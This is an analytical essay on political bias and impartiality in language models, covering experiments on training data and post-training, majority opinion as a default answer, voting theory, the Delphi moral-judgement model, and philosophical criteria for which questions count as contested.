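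Experiments confirm that changing the mix of texts can change a model's leaning, but by amounts that are hard to predict. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued training two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size. News outlets and Reddit each supplied one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning corpus. They then tested the models on the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that scores social and economic views from −10 to 10.

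Left-leaning corpora generally moved the models left, and right-leaning corpora moved them right. The largest reported shift took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. The Reddit corpora changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average and the news corpora by 0.64, and more data and longer training did not push it to either extreme. Because the researchers varied the training texts, this is better evidence of causation than a correlation between a model and its corpus. But both models are now obsolete, and RoBERTa fills in blanks instead of writing replies, so its scores depend on whether it assigned higher probability to words like "agree" or "disagree".

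Feng and colleagues also warn that filtering or adding texts to remove political bias could lead to censorship and exclude some people from political participation. A developer who gives less weight to one side's texts is deciding how much influence that side's writers should have on the model.

### Balanced texts on one subject

In the more recent *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on answers to 200 economics questions. One version of the answers leaned right, another leaned left, and in a third each answer was balanced individually. They then had GPT-4.1 rate the political lean of the trained models' replies from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

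The balanced answers moved the average rating on new economics questions from 0.54 to 0.50, the midpoint. But they also moved the model to the right on all ten other topics, from 0.02 on cultural taste to 0.11 on criminal justice. In another version, which used practical questions about business and finance, balanced answers hardly changed the model's lean on those ten topics. So two sets of balanced answers can have different effects on topics that neither covers.

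Training the model on the 200 balanced economics answers did not make it balanced on every other topic. When forced to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, it chose the left-leaning one 95% of the time on criminal justice and 49% of the time on cultural taste.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 3, a smaller model from Google, and training on the balanced answers again moved it right. Whether this made it more balanced depends on the measure. Gemma started left of the midpoint on the ratings, at 0.58, so the shift brought it closer. But it already leaned right on the forced choices, where it chose the left-leaning option 39% of the time, and the shift to 32% moved it further from the midpoint. A developer would have to decide which measure defines the middle before knowing whether the training had helped.

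### Limiting each author's weight

Instead of weighting positions, a developer could limit how much each author counts. In the example of the 1,000 residents, counting at most ten posts per author leaves all 120 posts for A but only 200 of the 1,000 posts for B. B's share falls from 89% to 62.5%, which is its share of the authors.

The corpus now represents its writers more fairly, because prolific writers no longer count for more than others, but this doesn't make the model impartial. A model that matched the capped posts would favour B in 62.5% of its replies to an open question. Even if the developer could match the residents' actual views, the model would favour A in 60% of its replies and still fail the swap test.

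This relies on an outside judgement that authors should count equally, regardless of how much they know or have to say. The developer also needs to know who wrote what, and that information is often missing from crawled pages. A cap per account would be easy to evade, because a campaigner with 50 accounts would get 50 times the allowance of a resident with one.

### Adding balance after likelihood training

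Developers usually add balance later, through post-training or instructions in the prompt. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 84 unfinished sentences. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Donald Trump's presidency was" with "a disaster for the environment". The side it took changed with the wording, as we would expect of a model that imitates many writers. The post-trained version described the Medicare proposal neutrally and, on abortion, listed arguments for and against.

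Tam also compared the two versions along a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. Post-training shrank the range of values along this direction more than fourfold but did not remove it, and amplifying it can bring partisan text back. Tam concludes that post-training adds a norm of neutrality without erasing the model's information about partisanship. The direction came from the post-trained model, so the base model's values along it don't reliably indicate left or right.

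A method that trains directly for symmetry shows that the new norm needs a standard. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from unequal treatment that a single reply would not reveal. In one of its examples, GPT-5.5 agreed to write a strong critique of Christianity and listed ten kinds of harm. When asked to do the same for Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and blamed harms mostly on extremists and particular governments.

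To reduce such differences, they trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning, which makes replies that score well more probable. For each topic, another model wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning reference text. A judge model gave the highest score to replies midway between the two. The reward also depended on helpfulness, so that evasive replies would not score well. On a separate set of prompts, the reward depended on helpfulness alone.

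The training used about 1,000 prompts. On matched topics such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, a score for equal tone and framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and a score for "helpfulness consistency" rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Despite its name, the second score is the average helpfulness of individual replies, so a model that was half-helpful to both sides would score about 50% while treating them equally. A score of 95.1% still limits how unequal the help can be, because it leaves few unhelpful replies on either side. Training also raised the model's score from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's public set of paired political requests, which differ substantially from the training prompts.

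Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if their reference texts lean one way, the model will learn to treat that lean as "balanced". They also note that the midpoint between left and right on an issue may not be the consensus position.

Instructions in the prompt also depend on somebody's standard, and they may work less well. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, tone and framing became more equal, but helpfulness fell at about the same rate.

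### Rewarding a model for covering several perspectives

Another approach rewards a model for including many perspectives in one reply. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) took this approach in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They began with a dataset of social situations, each with a list of perspectives that a language model had generated and people had reviewed. They removed near-duplicates and made sure every situation had at least five perspectives.

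The models first learned the format from 16,000 example replies, then trained by reinforcement learning on 12,000 situations. A program matched the perspectives in each reply one to one with those on the list, so that no listed perspective counted twice. A reply could earn up to 1.5 points for covering the list, 0.3 for avoiding repetition and 0.2 for following the format. Without the reward for avoiding repetition, replies became longer and more repetitive.

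The coverage score in the table is the average probability, as estimated by an automatic classifier, that a reply expressed the listed perspectives. The next column gives the share of cases in which that probability exceeded 0.33, a fairly low bar. The last column gives scores from 0 to 1 on a separate benchmark of social and political questions.

| Model | Coverage score | Above 0.33 | Separate benchmark |
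|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with no explicit request for several perspectives | 21.0 | 16.5% | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several perspectives | 27.3 | 25.6% | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | 52.4% | 0.441 |
| Qwen3-8B after the training, with no explicit request | 47.2 | 78.1% | 0.428 |

The training let a small model beat a much larger one on questions from the same dataset, but GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead on the separate benchmark. So some of the small model's advantage probably came from learning what kinds of perspectives the lists contained and how they were phrased, although it also improved considerably on the benchmark.

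The outside standard here is the lists, which Fu and colleagues note may favour the values of majority groups. The reward also depends only on whether a perspective appears, not on how fairly the reply describes it.

### A mirror as material for an impartial assistant

Defenders of likelihood training can accept all of this and still argue that a model that mirrors its corpus is the best starting point. To predict a corpus in which 30% of the texts oppose car-free streets, a model has to learn how opponents argue. That share determines how often the model makes their case in response to an open question, but it can make the case every time someone asks for it. An assistant built on the model could then present both sides fairly. Removing partisan writing from the corpus would leave the assistant with less material to draw on.

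Feng and colleagues found some support for this when they combined the predictions of several versions of RoBERTa with different political leanings. The combination detected hate speech more accurately than the best single version (90.2% against 88.8% on one dataset), so the versions had evidently learned different things from their texts. However, detecting hate speech is an easier case than a political dispute, because people had already labeled the correct answers.

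Graham and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can speak for either side. They showed GPT-4.1 five right-leaning or five left-leaning answers about economics, then asked it new economics questions. The right-leaning examples moved the rating of its answers from 0.54 to 0.32 and the left-leaning ones moved it to 0.76, a shift of 0.22 each way. When they instead told it to be an economist with a particular outlook, the rating shifted 0.35 to the right but only 0.13 to the left. GPT-4.1 had been through post-training, so we can't tell from these results what likelihood training alone would produce. The ratings also measure how far a reply leans, not the quality of its argument.

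Models give less complete answers when they have to find the perspectives themselves. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, asking Qwen3-8B for several perspectives raised its coverage score by only about 6 points. GPT-5.4 passed the 0.33 threshold in 61.9% of cases when the list had five perspectives, but in 48.2% when it had more than ten. These tests weight every listed perspective equally and don't record how many people hold each one, so they can't show whether the missing ones were mainly minority views.

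How well a model can present a minority's case also depends on what its supporters wrote. If opponents of car-free streets wrote only slogans, a model asked for their best argument has to build one from other texts about parking, shops or disability, and the result may be an argument that no opponent would recognise. Someone must also decide which positions to include. An assistant told to give "both sides" may leave out residents who want more car-free streets but with exemptions.

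## Is majority or most common online opinion a principled default?

A developer who would rather not choose a standard of balance could have a model default to the most common view, giving that answer when a user has not asked for a particular perspective. A default is principled only if the reason for it still holds when the other side is ahead. For example, someone who wants a model to favour car-free streets because 70% of people support them must accept the opposite answer if support falls to 30%.

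Majority opinion is not a principled default on contested questions, although it is some evidence on questions of fact. The most common online opinion is an even weaker default, because it can differ from what most people think. In the example of 1,000 residents, 60% wanted more car-free streets but 81% of the filtered posts opposed them, so the two defaults would give opposite answers.

### The case for following the majority

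A partial defence comes from *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), which describes Delphi, a model that predicts moral judgements. The paper points out that society has not agreed on general moral principles. Scientists who picked the principles themselves would impose their own values on the system, which the paper considers an inappropriate role for scientists alone. It argues that learning from many people's judgements avoids this. A later version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), claims only that the method minimises the role of researchers' own values. Neither version claims that the most common judgement is right.

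A fuller defence would cite the mathematician Kenneth May, who proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Majority rule ignores the content of the options, so a developer who follows it needs no opinion about car-free streets. More people also agree with the majority's answer than with its opposite.

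Majority opinion is easier to check than fairness. If a company claims that 62% of adults in a survey favour a policy, critics can repeat the survey, but they can only offer a rival judgement when it claims that its model's answer is balanced.

Following the majority does not entirely keep a developer from imposing values, because the developer still has to choose whose majority to follow. In the example, the answer depends on whether the developer counts residents or their posts. The developer also chooses the wording of the question, the options and the date. A developer who follows the majority can then disclaim the resulting view, which they could be asked to defend if they had stated it as their own. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) complain in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that Delphi's answers seem to come from the people, but that no particular person, organisation or company is accountable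 for them.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The idea that crowds are wise has a mathematical basis. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose that n people (an odd number) each judge a yes-or-no question, that each is right with probability p, and that their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

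P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. As the group grows, this chance rises towards 100% if p is above one half and falls towards zero if p is below one half.

| Who judges | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| One person, right 55% of the time | 55% |
| 105 independent people, each right 55% of the time | 85% |
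| Five such people who write 21 posts each | 59% |
| One such person who writes 53 posts, and 52 who write one each | 55% |
| 105 independent people, each right 45% of the time | 15% |

The second, third and fourth rows each describe 105 judgements or posts, so a reader could not distinguish them by counting posts. When five authors write 21 posts each, they contribute only five independent judgements, and the majority of posts is right when at least three of the authors are. When one author writes 53 of the 105 posts, the majority view is whatever that author thinks. Online participation is unequal enough to make this a practical problem.

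Limiting each author to one post would not make their opinions independent. If all 105 people learned about car-free streets from the same newspaper article and trusted it, their majority would be right exactly as often as the article.

The last row applies to popular misconceptions. When most people are more likely to be wrong than right about a question, the majority of a large crowd is more likely to be wrong than a single person. Nobody can identify such questions from a count alone, because a large majority may mean either that people know the answer or that they share a mistake.

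The theorem also needs a question with a correct answer, such as whether car-free streets reduce traffic injuries. Whether a city should have more of them depends partly on how to weigh a shopkeeper's trade against a pedestrian's safety, and people who agree on every fact may still disagree about that. Talat and colleagues make this point using a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. They call it a category error to treat morality as the same sort of question.

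Jiang and colleagues allow for two ways to defend relying on many people's moral judgements. Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, could expect the average of many judgements to approach the truth, just as the average of many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. Anti-realists could treat the same judgements as material from which people construct a morality. Jiang and colleagues don't choose between these views.

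Even a moral realist needs a reason to think that people's moral errors cancel out. If people overestimate an ox's weight by 50 kg on average, the average of a thousand guesses will also be about 50 kg too high. A shared prejudice skews moral judgements in the same way, and we can't check them against an independent measurement, as we could by weighing the ox.

### Posts are not votes

An election gives each adult one vote on a question that everyone knows about in advance. Each side has time to campaign and persuade the other, constitutional rights limit what the winners can do to the losers, and the losers can try again. A corpus has none of these features. Some writers have far more weight in it than others, and most people have none. Its writers were arguing with a neighbour or reviewing a café, and did not know that their text would influence what a language model tells other people.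 Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that many of them never consented to the use of their text and are unaware of it.

May's theorem does not support using the most common online opinion as a default. Majority rule is appealing because it treats all voters alike, whereas counting posts gives more weight to people who post more.

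Talat and colleagues describe a model that turns a set of existing judgements into verdicts as "populism without democracy", because it appeals to a majority but gives people no way to take part or argue back. They consider the right to contest prevailing norms essential because societies revise their ethics through disagreement. Residents who lose a local referendum can campaign to reverse it, but if they dislike a model's default, they can write more posts and hope that a crawler finds them, which again favors the most prolific writers.

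Holding a real vote on what the model should say, with one vote per citizen after a public debate, would fix many of these problems. But a vote usually settles what a community will do, not what its members should think. If a city votes on whether to close a street to cars, it has to do one or the other, so the losing side has to live with the result. The losing side does not have to agree with it, and nobody expects the public library to remove that side's pamphlets. A model that adopted the winning view as its own answer would be treating the vote as a decision about what to think, where no collective decision was needed.

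In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people need protection from "the tyranny of the prevailing opinion and feeling" as well as from tyrannical officials. He reasoned that an unpopular opinion may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the popular one lacks. Even when it is false, arguing with it keeps people aware of the reasons for what they believe. A model that defaults to majority opinion does not silence anyone, so the danger is smaller than with censorship, but it grows as more people get their first account of a dispute from the same few systems.

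Mill also noticed that people who trust "the world" trust the part of it they know. He wrote that the influences that made someone an Anglican in London would have made the same person a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. A majority default also depends on place. If developers took it from each country's public, the model would endorse a policy on one side of a border and reject it on the other, though the arguments were the same.

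### What people hold and what they ought to hold

"Most people think this is wrong" describes people's opinions, so it can be true even when the act isn't wrong. Talat and colleagues give the example of discrimination against Roma, which much of Europe tolerates and majorities in some areas support. A model trained on those majorities' opinions could learn to describe it as acceptable.

"Most people believe X" implies "people ought to believe X" only with an extra premise, such as "people ought to believe what most people believe". Counting opinions can't establish that premise, because anyone who doubts that a majority can settle what we ought to believe will also doubt that it can settle this. The premise may even be self-defeating. If most people think that moral questions should not be settled by counting heads, then the majority has rejected the rule that gives it authority.

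Majority opinion also changes over time. Talat and colleagues quote Mill's remark, in *Principles of Political Economy*, that a belief everyone holds in one age can seem absurd to the next. Mill's example was the belief that money is the same thing as wealth, so the warning covers errors of fact as well as of morals. A follow-up paper, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), adds that a model trained on people's judgements can at best imitate the population that supplied them, at the time it did so. A web corpus can mix texts from different times, so its most common view may be one that the public has already given up. For example, American opinion on same-sex marriage went from majority opposition to majority support within about two decades, and a corpus can hold texts from both periods.

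Majority opinion is still relevant to ethics. A developer whose moral judgement conflicts with nearly everyone's has good reason to check it again, though the developer may still be right.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

Following the majority on every question can commit a model to a contradiction, even when each person's answers are consistent. Suppose a city's residents form three equal groups and are asked whether more car-free streets would make the city safer (P), whether the city can afford them (Q), and whether both are true (P and Q).

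| Group | P: safer | Q: affordable | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second third | Yes | No | No |
| Last third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (67%) | Yes (67%) | No (67%) |

A model that follows the majority on each question could tell a user that more car-free streets would make the city safer and that the city can afford them, but deny that they are both safer and affordable. This problem is called the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method can always produce complete and consistent collective judgements if it accepts any combination of individually consistent views, treats all people alike and applies the same rule to every proposition.

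The city could avoid the inconsistency by voting only on P and on Q separately and deducing the rest, which would lead it to accept "P and Q". If it voted only on "P and Q", it would reject that claim. Both methods follow a majority, but they give opposite answers to the question that matters for policy, so the developer has to choose between them for some reason other than the vote count.

Only some forms of mirroring avoid the contradiction. A model that draws each answer separately, with two-thirds or one-third odds, will contradict itself in 48% of conversations (13 of 27). A model that first draws one of the three groups and then gives all of that group's answers will always be consistent. A model that reports the three percentages is also consistent, because 67% of people can accept each premise while 33% accept both.

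Talat and colleagues raised a related objection to Delphi, that people's conflicting judgements cannot form a single ethical framework. Jiang and colleagues replied that moral philosophers routinely start from inconsistent intuitions and work towards consistent principles. The reply is fair, but philosophers have reasons for revising or discarding particular intuitions. Counting opinions provides no such reasons, and in the example each person's views were already consistent.

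### Why repeated opinions should not gain weight

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem with duplicate options. They call options clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman introduced a condition called independence of clones. A voting method satisfies it if adding a clone of one option does not change the winner, except that one clone may replace another.

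The Borda count fails this test. Voters rank the options, and each option scores one point for every option ranked below it. If 60 residents prefer plan A and 40 prefer plan B, A wins by 60 points to 40. Suppose someone then adds B2, a slight rewording of plan B, and everyone ranks it just below B. B now beats A by 140 points to 120, although no one has changed their mind about A and B.

| Ranking | Voters | Points for A | Points for B | Points for B2 |
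|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, B2 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| B, B2, A | 40 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 140 | 40 |

B now wins, although 60% still prefer A. Under other methods, clones hurt their own side. If each voter names one favourite and A's 60 supporters divide evenly between two versions of A, each version gets 30 votes and B wins with 40. In the same way, a majority view expressed in many different sentences can lose to one repeated slogan.

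Post-training can have this problem too. Developers often ask annotators which of two answers they prefer, then use those choices to fit a reward function that scores every answer. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show that the standard fitting method ranks answers by their average win rate in comparisons, much like the Borda count. They prove that adding a near-copy of an existing answer can change the scores substantially, even with perfect data about how often each answer wins.

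Their remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble others. They treat possible answers as points in a space and weight each answer in the data by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In their illustration, three answers sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer raises the combined weight at that corner from 0.375 to 0.42. If every answer counted equally, it would have risen from a third to a half. They prove that scores fitted with these weights change very little when someone adds a sufficiently close copy.

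Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. With the weighted method, the scores for the three topics changed little. They tested only one prompt, with simulated annotators, and draw no conclusion about how common near-copies are in real data.

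Their theorem is about duplicate options, whereas repeated posts in a corpus are more like duplicate ballots, so it applies to a corpus only by analogy. But the reasoning behind it carries over. We learn almost nothing new about people's preferences from a copy, so a copy should hardly affect a summary of those preferences. This does not apply to identical texts from different people, such as signatures on a petition.

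Someone also has to decide when two opinions are similar enough to count as copies. A program that compares texts may score "expand car-free streets" and "expand car-free streets with exemptions for residents" as nearly identical, but the difference would matter to a disabled driver.

A result in the same paper weakens the argument that the majority's answer suits the most people. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always recover a population's average strength of preference from comparisons, even with two people, two answers and unlimited data. In their model, someone with a preference of strength 5 picks the favoured answer 99.3% of the time and someone with a preference of strength 50 picks it practically every time, so their choices look almost the same. Counting opinions has the same defect in a simpler form, since it gives a cyclist's mild preference for a quieter street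 the same weight as a shopkeeper's fear of bankruptcy.

### Delphi, 2021 to 2023

The Allen Institute for AI put the idea of learning morality from ordinary people into practice with Delphi, a model it released in October 2021. Jiang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Users typed in a situation and received a short verdict. Delphi rated "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad.

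Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements on unseen situations 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and, in the 2025 version of the paper, 79.5% for GPT-4. These figures measure how well a model predicts crowdworkers' judgements, and provide little information about contested questions. Divisive issues such as capital punishment were deliberately left out of one of the source datasets.

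Tests of this kind can also favour majority views. Jiang and colleagues took a majority vote as the correct answer in their test set, and Talat and colleagues report that three crowdworkers voted. If a question divides people 70/30, a vote of three goes to the larger side 78% of the time. A model that always gave the majority view would therefore score 78% on such questions, and one that reproduced the 70/30 split would score 61%.

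The public demonstration received more than four million queries and much ridicule. Delphi approved of genocide "if it creates jobs", and found practising the drums acceptable at 12:15 but rude at 12:30. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi considered spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents acceptable but spending $15 billion wasteful. The institute added a disclaimer to the website within days and soon afterwards required users to accept terms and conditions. Many of these errors were failures of consistency or language, and no majority of crowdworkers had endorsed them.

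Talat and colleagues' deeper objection would apply even to a model that made no such errors. Jiang and colleagues called Delphi descriptive, meaning that it recorded what people believe. Talat and colleagues answered that any system that issues moral judgements also prescribes, because calling an act wrong implies that people should not do it.

In reply, Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. They wrote that presenting the dominant opinion as one everyone should follow would take further arguments, which they did not offer. They also opposed using Delphi as a moral authority. The comparison would work for a model that answered "Most of the Americans we asked think this is wrong", but Delphi answered "It's wrong" without identifying whose view that was.

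Jiang and colleagues also checked Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and counted every disagreement with the declaration as an error, whatever the crowdworkers thought. They combined 38 rights with 213 social groups and found that Delphi failed to affirm a right in 1.3% of cases, most often for poor and homeless people and others of low social status. The figure fell to 0.68% after they trained Delphi on 200,000 more judgements, chosen largely to cover questions about such groups. They noted that the declaration itself excludes the opinions of people who support slavery.

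This follows the later work of John Rawls, whose 1951 proposal for a "decision procedure for ethics" inspired Delphi. By 1971 Rawls held that common judgements and general principles should correct each other, a process he called reflective equilibrium. Even in 1951, he counted only considered judgements from people he regarded as competent to make them.

In *Apolitical Intelligence?*, Rystrøm (2023) audited Delphi on political disputes by having it judge statements adapted from ISideWith's questions on social issues. ISideWith is a website that matches Americans with political parties. If Delphi reflected public opinion, it should have been less certain about the issues that divided people most. Rystrøm measured division as four times the share in favour times the share against, which gives 1 for an even split, 0.84 for 70/30 and 0.36 for 90/10. Delphi was confident about most statements,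 and its uncertainty was unrelated to how divided people were.

Rystrøm also scored how closely Delphi's answers matched those of each party's supporters, on a scale from 0 to 1. Delphi scored 0.11 higher for Democrats than for all users, and 0.14 lower for Republicans. Rystrøm acknowledges that the website's users are probably not representative of Americans, so part of the gap could come from the comparison data.

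Overconfidence could account for another part. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, and the groups are the same size, so 60% of people support it overall. A model that always gives the majority's answer would score 0.9 for Democrats, 0.3 for Republicans and only 0.6 for the public. It could therefore look partisan in this audit, and that judgment would be partly fair, because its answer is one that most Democrats support and most Republicans oppose.

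### The alternatives

A developer who still wants a default answer has better sources for it than the most common online opinion.

| Source of the answer | Does each person count once? | Have people heard both sides? | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common online opinion | No | Not necessarily | What people write |
| Representative survey | Yes, approximately | Not necessarily | What a stated public thinks |
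| Deliberative panel | Yes, within the panel | Yes | What the public might think after discussion |
| Expert opinion | No, only experts count | Usually | The best current answer to a factual question |

A representative survey doesn't give prolific writers extra weight, and statisticians can estimate its margin of error, which nobody can do for a corpus. With a random sample of 1,000 people, a result is usually within about 3 percentage points of the true figure. But surveys cover few of the questions that users ask, and they go out of date. Most importantly, even a perfect survey measures only what people think, so it is the right source for "What do residents want?" but no better than other counts at showing what they ought to want.

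A deliberative panel adds the discussion that both posts and surveys lack. In Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 randomly chosen citizens heard evidence and arguments about abortion before making recommendations. Voters then made the final decision in a 2018 referendum. A panel of that size could differ from the public by 10 percentage points through chance alone, and its organisers influence the result when they choose the speakers and briefing papers. Panels are also slow and expensive, so a developer could use one to settle general rules for a model but hardly to answer each question.

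On factual questions, experts are usually the best source. By Condorcet's formula, the majority of five independent experts who are each right 80% of the time is right 94% of the time, more often than the majority of 105 independent people who are each right 55% of the time. Experts can also share a mistake because they have read the same studies. Their authority is also limited to factual questions. A transport researcher can say how car-free streets affect injuries and sales, but has no special standing to say how many lost sales a prevented injury is worth.

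The remaining option is to give the model no default answer to the contested part of a question. It would still report the facts, and could give survey results if it named the population surveyed. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a review of attempts to build ethics into machines, describes a similar rule in which a machine may not act on its own where people have not reached a consensus on the most ethical course. It also notes that people then lose whatever benefit the machine's action would have brought. That loss is serious for a car that has to brake or swerve, but much smaller for a model asked about car-free streets, because the user can read the arguments and decide.

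## Is impartiality a sounder default?

On contested questions, impartiality is a sounder default than majority opinion because the reasons for it don't depend on which side is ahead. A shopkeeper has the same reason to want a fair hearing on car-free streets whether the city favours or opposes them. But impartiality alone can't settle which questions are contested or which positions deserve a hearing, so a developer has to decide both.

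### Reasons to favour no side

The moral case for impartiality is that it respects people's own judgement. Someone who asks a model about abortion may simply adopt its verdict if it gives one, but still has to decide if it gives the arguments on each side. Fisher and colleagues, who argue that full political neutrality is impossible but worth approaching, add that neutrality is a way of acknowledging that values conflict. Impartiality matters more for a model than for a newspaper columnist, because one model can give the same verdict to millions of people.

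People can also disagree reasonably. For example, two residents may accept the same facts about car-free streets but weigh trade and safety differently. If a developer can't settle the question any better than they can, it has little justification for building its own answer into a model. This argument assumes only that nobody has shown which answer is best, not that all answers are equally good.

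Finally, opposing sides can both use a model that treats them fairly. If cyclists and shopkeepers each recognise their own case in its replies, they can rely on it to check facts and learn what the other side thinks. A model that endorsed the majority's answer would give the minority a reason to distrust it on other subjects too.

Trust is the least certain of these benefits. Fisher and colleagues note that people prefer models that reinforce their own views, and that what seems neutral from one political perspective may seem biased from another. A company that only wanted to please its users might do better to agree with each of them.

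### Which questions are contested?

Teachers face the same problem when they decide whether to steer pupils towards an answer or leave a question open. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) discusses three criteria from the debate among philosophers of education, drawing mainly on Robert Dearden (1981) and Michael Hand (2008).

Under the behavioural criterion, a question is contested if people disagree about it. Under the political criterion, which Hand states for moral questions, it is contested if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as freedom and equality, don't entail an answer. Under the epistemic criterion, which Hand defends, it is contested if people can hold opposing views "without those views being contrary to reason".

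| Criterion | Are routine childhood vaccines safe for nearly all children? | Should abortion be legal? | Is slavery wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Contested | Contested | Not contested today, but contested in the United States in 1850 |
| Political | No verdict, because values can't establish a medical fact | Unclear, because both sides appeal to public values | Not contested, if public values include freedom for everyone |
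| Epistemic | Not contested, because the evidence is very strong | Contested, on most accounts | Not contested, if there can be decisive reasons for a moral claim |

Vaccine safety counts as contested under the behavioural criterion because many people doubt it, even though their doubts don't weaken the medical evidence. Dearden pointed out that children in a classroom may disagree about the capital of a country, and that treating every such dispute as open encourages them to think that truth is whatever a group believes. The criterion also doesn't specify how many people must disagree. A few people deny that the Holocaust happened, and a determined group could make almost any question contested by disputing it.

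The behavioural criterion can also miss open questions. Hand observes that some questions with several defensible answers cause little dispute because few people care about them. Even if nobody is arguing about which of two forgotten poets was better, a model should not pick one.

It helps to separate disagreement among experts from disagreement between experts and the public, a distinction the U.S. Intellectual History Blog attributes to the philosopher Emily Robertson. Vaccine safety is an example of the second kind. A model can report that many people distrust vaccines without treating the medical question as open. Bezalel, in *Of Conspiracy and Controversy*, likewise concludes that the behavioural and political criteria fail for conspiracy theories, and that teachers need the epistemic criterion, although it isn't enough by itself.

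The political criterion is hard to apply to abortion, because supporters of legal abortion appeal to women's freedom and equality, while opponents appeal to the equal protection of every human life. Existing law doesn't help much. The US Constitution protected a right to abortion until 2022, when the Supreme Court withdrew it. A model that took its public values from constitutional law would have had to change its answer that day, although the moral arguments had not changed. Anders and Shudak describe a slower change with divorce, which went from clearly wrong by public standards to controversial, and then to clearly acceptable.

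Anders and Shudak count abortion as contested under the epistemic criterion because people reach opposing positions through reasoned thought. Many committed people on each side would disagree, because they think the other side's position is contrary to reason. Applying the criterion therefore requires someone to decide whether a dispute is open, and the parties to the dispute are poor judges of that.

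Slavery is the hardest case for impartiality because most people regard it as a settled moral question. Fisher and colleagues propose a flowchart for choosing how a model should reply, in which one step is to check whether a topic has several commonly debated perspectives. They give "Should we have slavery?" as an example with little or no debate. This check gives the right result today, but in the United States in 1850, when slavery was widely debated, a model that used it would have presented slaveholders' views respectfully.

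A defender of the political criterion could reply that slavery violated values the country already professed. But the law of the time protected slavery, so the result depends on whether "public values" means professed ideals or actual institutions. Hand objects that promoting whatever moral view a society currently favours is "scarcely philosophically respectable".

The epistemic criterion gives the same answer about slavery in 1850 as today, because the reasons against slavery were as good then as they are now. This works only if people can know moral claims as well as factual ones. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, describes an alternative in which science settles the questions it can and community agreement settles moral ones. That arrangement would have failed in a community that agreed slavery was acceptable. Hand's criterion avoids this problem by applying one standard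 to every kind of claim, but it does not help a sceptic who thinks nobody can know moral truths.

The epistemic criterion gives the most defensible results of the three, although Hand's own arguments for it apply mainly to schools. He argues that if teachers stay neutral whenever people disagree, pupils will learn that "consensus, rather than evidence or argument, is the proper warrant for belief". Tillson accepts Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith's reply that pupils may instead conclude that the teacher wants them to work out the answer themselves. Hand also argues that if a belief lacks decisive support, a teacher can instil it only by non-rational means. Tillson answers that a teacher could offer a good argument that falls short of proof. Hand reconsiders the objections in *Revisited* (2026) and still defends the criterion.

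Tillson's narrower defence suits language models better. He argues that teachers should follow the epistemic criterion for "momentous" propositions, where being wrong or uninformed has serious consequences. One example is the claim that smoking greatly increases the risk of cancer. Vaccine safety is also momentous. A parent who decides against a vaccine after reading an evenly balanced reply can suffer the same harm whether a teacher or a chatbot wrote it.

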